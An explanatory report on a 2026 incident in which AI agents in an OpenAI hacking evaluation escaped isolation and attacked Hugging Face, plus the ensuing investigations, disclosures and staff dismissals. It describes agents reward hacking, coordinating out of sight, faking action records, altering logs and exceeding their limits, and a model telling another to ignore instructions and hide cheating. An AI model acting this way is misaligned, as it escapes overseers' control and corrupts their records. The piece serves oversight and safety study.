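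Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He thinks this guarantees failures and, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* recounts, cites the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers build in several independent protections so that one failure does not cause a disaster. A company could run every fine-tuned test Adler asked for and still lack those protections.

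The press accounts of the essay do not settle the disputes of April 2025. Robinson is one of the few people outside OpenAI who probably know whether it fine-tuned its newer closed models for safety tests and why GPT-4.1 had no system card, but the accounts do not quote him on either question. They also do not report him accusing OpenAI of publishing false results.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. This answers the criticism of its speed better than the criticism of its culture, because a company can pause after an incident and still rely on incidents to know when to pause. Robinson and Adler also differ on the remedy. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson's essay concentrates on OpenAI's culture and does not discuss regulation, so it takes no position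 on a minimum testing period.

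## The 2026 Hugging Face attack, analysed with and without access

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a safety test in which OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability, and attacked a real company. Robinson cited this incident, the Hugging Face attack, as a failure of OpenAI's approach. OpenAI published an account of the attack and let three outside researchers examine some of its records. In the autumn it dismissed three of its safety staff, at least two of whom had worked on the investigation. Adler used only public information, so the attack is a good case for comparing what outsiders can learn with and without access.

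### What the agents did

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents look for weaknesses in software and a program scores their attempts. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents got around those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran on several models, but the main one was an unreleased research model that was comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had reduced safeguards.

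Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, collected the main figures in a letter to the company. He writes that about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. They faked records of their actions and tried to alter the logs.

The agents were trying to get a good score, which is a different aim from the self-preservation Adler looked for in his role-play tests. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was one of the three outside researchers. In his summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

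In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Ranjit Singh (2026) argues that describing the agents as having "gone rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions they acted under. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist at difficult tasks and left them considerable freedom in how to do so.

The trouble had started well before July. Casar's letter gives the first three dates below.

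| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first get past OpenAI's internet boundary |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity, and the evaluations continue |
| 5 July | The systems flag suspicious activity again, and the evaluations continue |
| 7–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face during this week, the only one that OpenAI put within the outside researchers' scope |
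| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network and stops the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI (2026) announced the attack in July as a security incident and later said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done. Its staff gave more details at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. OpenAI published the full account three weeks later in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

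According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour behind it had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. The company named contributing patterns including reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the testers did not intend) and persistence at tasks that seemed impossible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged warning signs it had missed or not acted on. A spokesperson later said that, with hindsight, the company could have responded sooner.

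OpenAI also says that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but hard to apply to a cybersecurity test, where agents are assigned the kind of break-in that would be suspicious if a customer requested it. A monitor that flagged every agent would have caught the attack but been useless, so the important figure is how often the same guardrails would have flagged agents that stayed within their assigned tasks.

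The company plans stronger security for its research systems, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, more work on alignment, and a central process for responding to incidents. The first two are close to Adler's April 2025 call for AI companies to log and search their internal use of advanced models.

The attack also shows a risk in another of Adler's requests, that companies test versions of their models that do not refuse. OpenAI was running models with reduced safeguards when it lost control of them. Companies still need these tests to know what their models can do. But a model that will attempt anything needs much stronger containment than the public version, and OpenAI had started the tests without it.

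In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (The New York Times, 29 September), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters saw the messages, so the evidence for the exchange is good, although it comes from employees who disagreed with the decision.

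### Adler's questions

Adler's newsletter essay on the subject is called "OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered", according to the Roots of Progress Institute. He raised several such questions in a September essay for The New York Times, which the Mexican newspaper Vanguardia carried in Spanish as *Trabajé en seguridad en OpenAI* ("I worked on safety at OpenAI"). He credits OpenAI with starting an outside investigation and publishing the findings, and notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed less about similar incidents of their own. But he objects that OpenAI restricted what the investigators could look at.

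| What Adler asked or objected to | What the August reports can show | What has come out since |
|---|---|---|
| Was there any limit the agents would not have crossed? | They recognised that their conduct was out of bounds, and about 700 went ahead | OpenAI's systems also tried to breach US government websites |
| Would they have disabled a hospital's computers? | Records of July cannot settle it | No public answer by mid-October |
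| What if the Pentagon, an OpenAI partner, used such agents for military goals? | Records of July cannot settle it | No public answer by mid-October |
| Why did OpenAI keep quiet about another incident, even when 31 members of Congress asked? | The incident fell outside the investigators' week | OpenAI says it resembled behaviour already made public |
| Did OpenAI press staff to limit the inquiry into that incident? | It fell outside the investigators' week | OpenAI denies it |

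The investigators found one agent that decided not to take part at all after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, so at least one agent had a limit on what it would do. The roughly 500 agents that did not join the attack are weaker evidence of such limits, because some of them may never have read about it.

Adler stresses that none of the 1,200 agents reported the others to OpenAI. If each had decided independently, this would be strong evidence that such agents almost never report. If each agent reports with probability q, the chance that all 1,200 stay silent is (1 − q)¹²⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once q is above 0.25%. But the agents were reading one another's messages. If they behaved more like ten groups that each made one decision, q could be as high as 26% by the same calculation. Either figure would be worrying in a system that companies want to run unattended, but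 in the second case, separating the agents might make reports far more likely.

The hospital question is a hypothetical, but a tester could turn it into an experiment. The tester would build a simulated network in which the easiest way to a high score runs through somebody else's computers, and label those computers as an online shop's in some runs and a hospital's in others. Then:

effect of the stakes = share of agents that attack the shop − share of agents that attack the hospital

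A value near zero would mean that the agents did not treat the hospital as a limit. But agents might also attack both because they recognised the simulation, so a bad result would need careful reading, as Adler's ScubaGPT results did. OpenAI has not released the model that led the attack, so only OpenAI could run this test on it or let somebody else do so.

The evidence since then mostly concerns the first question. Frenkel and colleagues count about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instruction. In some, the systems attacked organisations or tried to, and in others they hid mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet. The probing of government websites suggests that a target's identity did not reliably stop the agents, though probing a website is much less serious than shutting down a hospital.

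On 1 September Fortune (2026) asked three questions that Adler did not raise in his essay. It asked why OpenAI did not stop the evaluation and pause training when it discovered the message board, why the investigators could not use the internal model, and why the company had failed to keep about 10% of the agents' logs. If the losses were random, an event recorded in three agents' logs would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.1³) of disappearing from all of them. But these agents had tried to alter logs, so it isn't safe to assume the losses were random without an explanation.

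### The incident on a German wiki

The undisclosed incident in Adler's essay involved a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits to the wiki by OpenAI's agents, going back to mid-May. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI had known about the incident and not disclosed it. OpenAI responded that it had considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

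This explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI had a ready procedure for security breaches, but had traditionally treated misalignment as a research subject to write about in system cards. Still, the wiki became a public example of a company deciding alone and in private what was too familiar to mention. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI has also acknowledged other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems.

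On 16 September OpenAI released a framework for disclosing misalignment, together with reports on six incidents. In one, an unreleased model gave an agent unauthorised instructions during training, telling it to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. In another, from October 2025, a model could not find a source it needed, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it. OpenAI warned that the six cases don't show how often such things happen.

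Under the framework, researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until then, what the public hears will depend on the same kind of judgement that kept the wiki incident private. Constantin reports for The Next Web in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (2026) that on 6 October Altman said there were more incidents to come but none as severe as those already public, a comparison outsiders have no way to check.

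### Adler's proposals

Adler wants governments to slow AI development and set clearer safety rules, and he hoped the American and Chinese presidents would lay the groundwork for a treaty. His more detailed proposals are steps that any AI company could take without waiting for a law.

The first is a commitment to disclose incidents, including near misses, as aviation does. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Months before the attack, agents at OpenAI could not share files with one another until one of them put the files on the public internet. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but it was an early example of agents going outside their limits to coordinate.

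Disclosure can make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. Frenkel and colleagues write that OpenAI's models have been involved in the largest known number of worrying incidents. That number partly reflects how much OpenAI and outside observers have made public. A disclosure rule that applied to every company would make the counts easier to compare.

Adler also asks companies to decide in advance which incidents require outside oversight. METR, the nonprofit that employed the other two investigators, had made a similar request shortly after the attack became public. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. Deciding in advance would stop companies from waiting to see how embarrassing an incident is before choosing whether to involve outsiders.

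His third proposal is for tamper-evident records, which reveal any later change. A common way to build them is to give each log entry a short code, called a hash, that a program calculates from the entry and from the code before it:

code of entry n = H(entry n, code of entry n − 1)

Changing a single character in an old entry changes its code and every code after it. An agent can still damage the log, but if the company keeps copies of the codes on a machine that the agents cannot reach, a reviewer can recalculate the codes from the log and see where they stop matching the copies.

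This would have exposed changes to existing logs but not the faked records of actions, because a false entry also gets a valid code. To prevent faked records, the software that carries out an action has to write the record, and the agent that requested the action must have no way to write there. Adler also wants companies to make sure that AI systems cannot switch off their own alarms, and that any change to these controls passes a safety check before it takes effect.

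Finally, he wants companies to give up training methods that could make models harder to monitor. He cites allegations that OpenAI used such methods on GPT-6 Astra, its newest released model. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company did so only on a limited scale, and Adler replies that there is now evidence that Astra may be harder to monitor. The dispute matters for OpenAI's plan after the attack, which relies on reading models' reasoning. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

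Guidelight, the standards organisation Adler co-founded, recently graded the leading companies' safety practices and gave none of them more than a C+. Guidelight also campaigns for change, so its grades don't deserve much weight without the criteria behind them. Readers can judge each of the proposals on the events of July, without relying on the grades.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Greenblatt worked with them under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on 7–13 July. Much of what the public knows about how the agents planned the attack and tried to hide it comes from this 91-page report.

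OpenAI set that scope. The week covers 7 of the 49 days from the first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May to 13 July. OpenAI's security systems raised alarms on two dates, both before the week began. The researchers could therefore study in detail how the agents behaved during the attack, but were poorly placed to find out why people at OpenAI had let the evaluations continue. The scope also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure that continued after the week ended, according to Fortune (2026).

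Three people working for six days had at most 18 working days between them, so to read the complete records of about 1,200 agents, each would have had to cover 67 agents a day. They used AI models similar to those that had carried out the attack to help with the analysis. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' reasoning often swayed it. An investigator who believes an agent's explanation of itself will tend to understate how much was deliberate. People could check the AI's conclusions by reading a random sample of records in full and comparing their own conclusions, but the researchers did not have time for that.

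METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed no information important to METR's conclusions. So OpenAI could redact some information, and METR could tell readers about it. This is a reasonable safeguard for the conclusions METR reached, but it doesn't address those METR couldn't reach because the evidence lay outside the agreed week.

### Testing without seeing the secrets

A pilot audit of Google's Gemini in August 2026 used a different, double-blind design, in which the company kept its model secret from the tester and the tester kept its questions secret from the company. Keeping the questions secret stops a company from training its model on them. The possibility of such training is one reason to doubt newer models' perfect scores on Anthropic's published blackmail scenarios. Keeping the model secret removes a company's usual reason for refusing access.

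This kind of design suits a repeatable test with a fixed scoring rule. It works much less well for an event like the Hugging Face attack, where investigators don't know beforehand what they are looking for and need to follow one odd message to the next.

| | Adler | METR and Redwood | Double-blind audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Whether a company's statements fit together and match other public evidence | The agents' own messages and reasoning, mostly for one week | How a model does on tests its maker has not seen |
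| What it takes on trust | That the published accounts are accurate | That the records supplied were complete | That the audited model is the one people use, and that the shared system keeps both secrets |
| Who sets the terms | Adler, though OpenAI chooses what to publish | OpenAI | Both sides, since neither can run the test alone |

Adler's method is the least able to discover new facts, and his essay relies on METR's findings for what the agents did. But OpenAI could not limit what he asked, and he could connect the attack with the wiki incident, the training of Astra and the behaviour of other companies, all of which lay outside METR's scope. For an event like this one, investigators with access are needed to find the facts, while a critic without it is better placed to point out what they were not allowed to look for.

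OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees', Singh writes, and OpenAI supports a provision in a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, that would make independent verification mandatory. Employee-level access would largely solve the problem of the single week, but evaluators would still depend on employees willing to tell them where to look.

### The October dismissals

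In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 8 October they made their case publicly and released a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him verbally, and never in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, it didn't tell him what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

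Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances", and that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns.

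OpenAI replied on 9 October that an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. It agreed with the letter that the industry must preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. It did not say what information the researchers mishandled.

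The two accounts conflict about motive but overlap more on the facts than their tone suggests. Korbak and Balesni both say the company objected to how they dealt with outsiders, and OpenAI says it objected to how they handled information. Someone who briefs an investigator has to decide every day what they may share, and could break a rule in good faith. OpenAI could also enforce a rule strictly against people it wanted to get rid of. To tell these possibilities apart, an independent reviewer would need to see the policy and the messages in question, and to know whether the company kept other employees who had shared similar material.

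Critics see the dismissals as evidence that voluntary oversight is too weak. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, makes that argument in his Fortune article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). His argument applies even if OpenAI acted in good faith and had good grounds for all three dismissals, because the company investigated, decided and announced the result itself, and its remaining staff can't tell what is allowed. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with METR are safe will probably have fewer of them.

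The fired researchers fear OpenAI will use the episode to pull back from METR. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors and will announce details in the coming weeks. Those contracts should show whether METR is still among the assessors, whether OpenAI can still limit them to one week, and whether employees may speak to them without a manager's permission.
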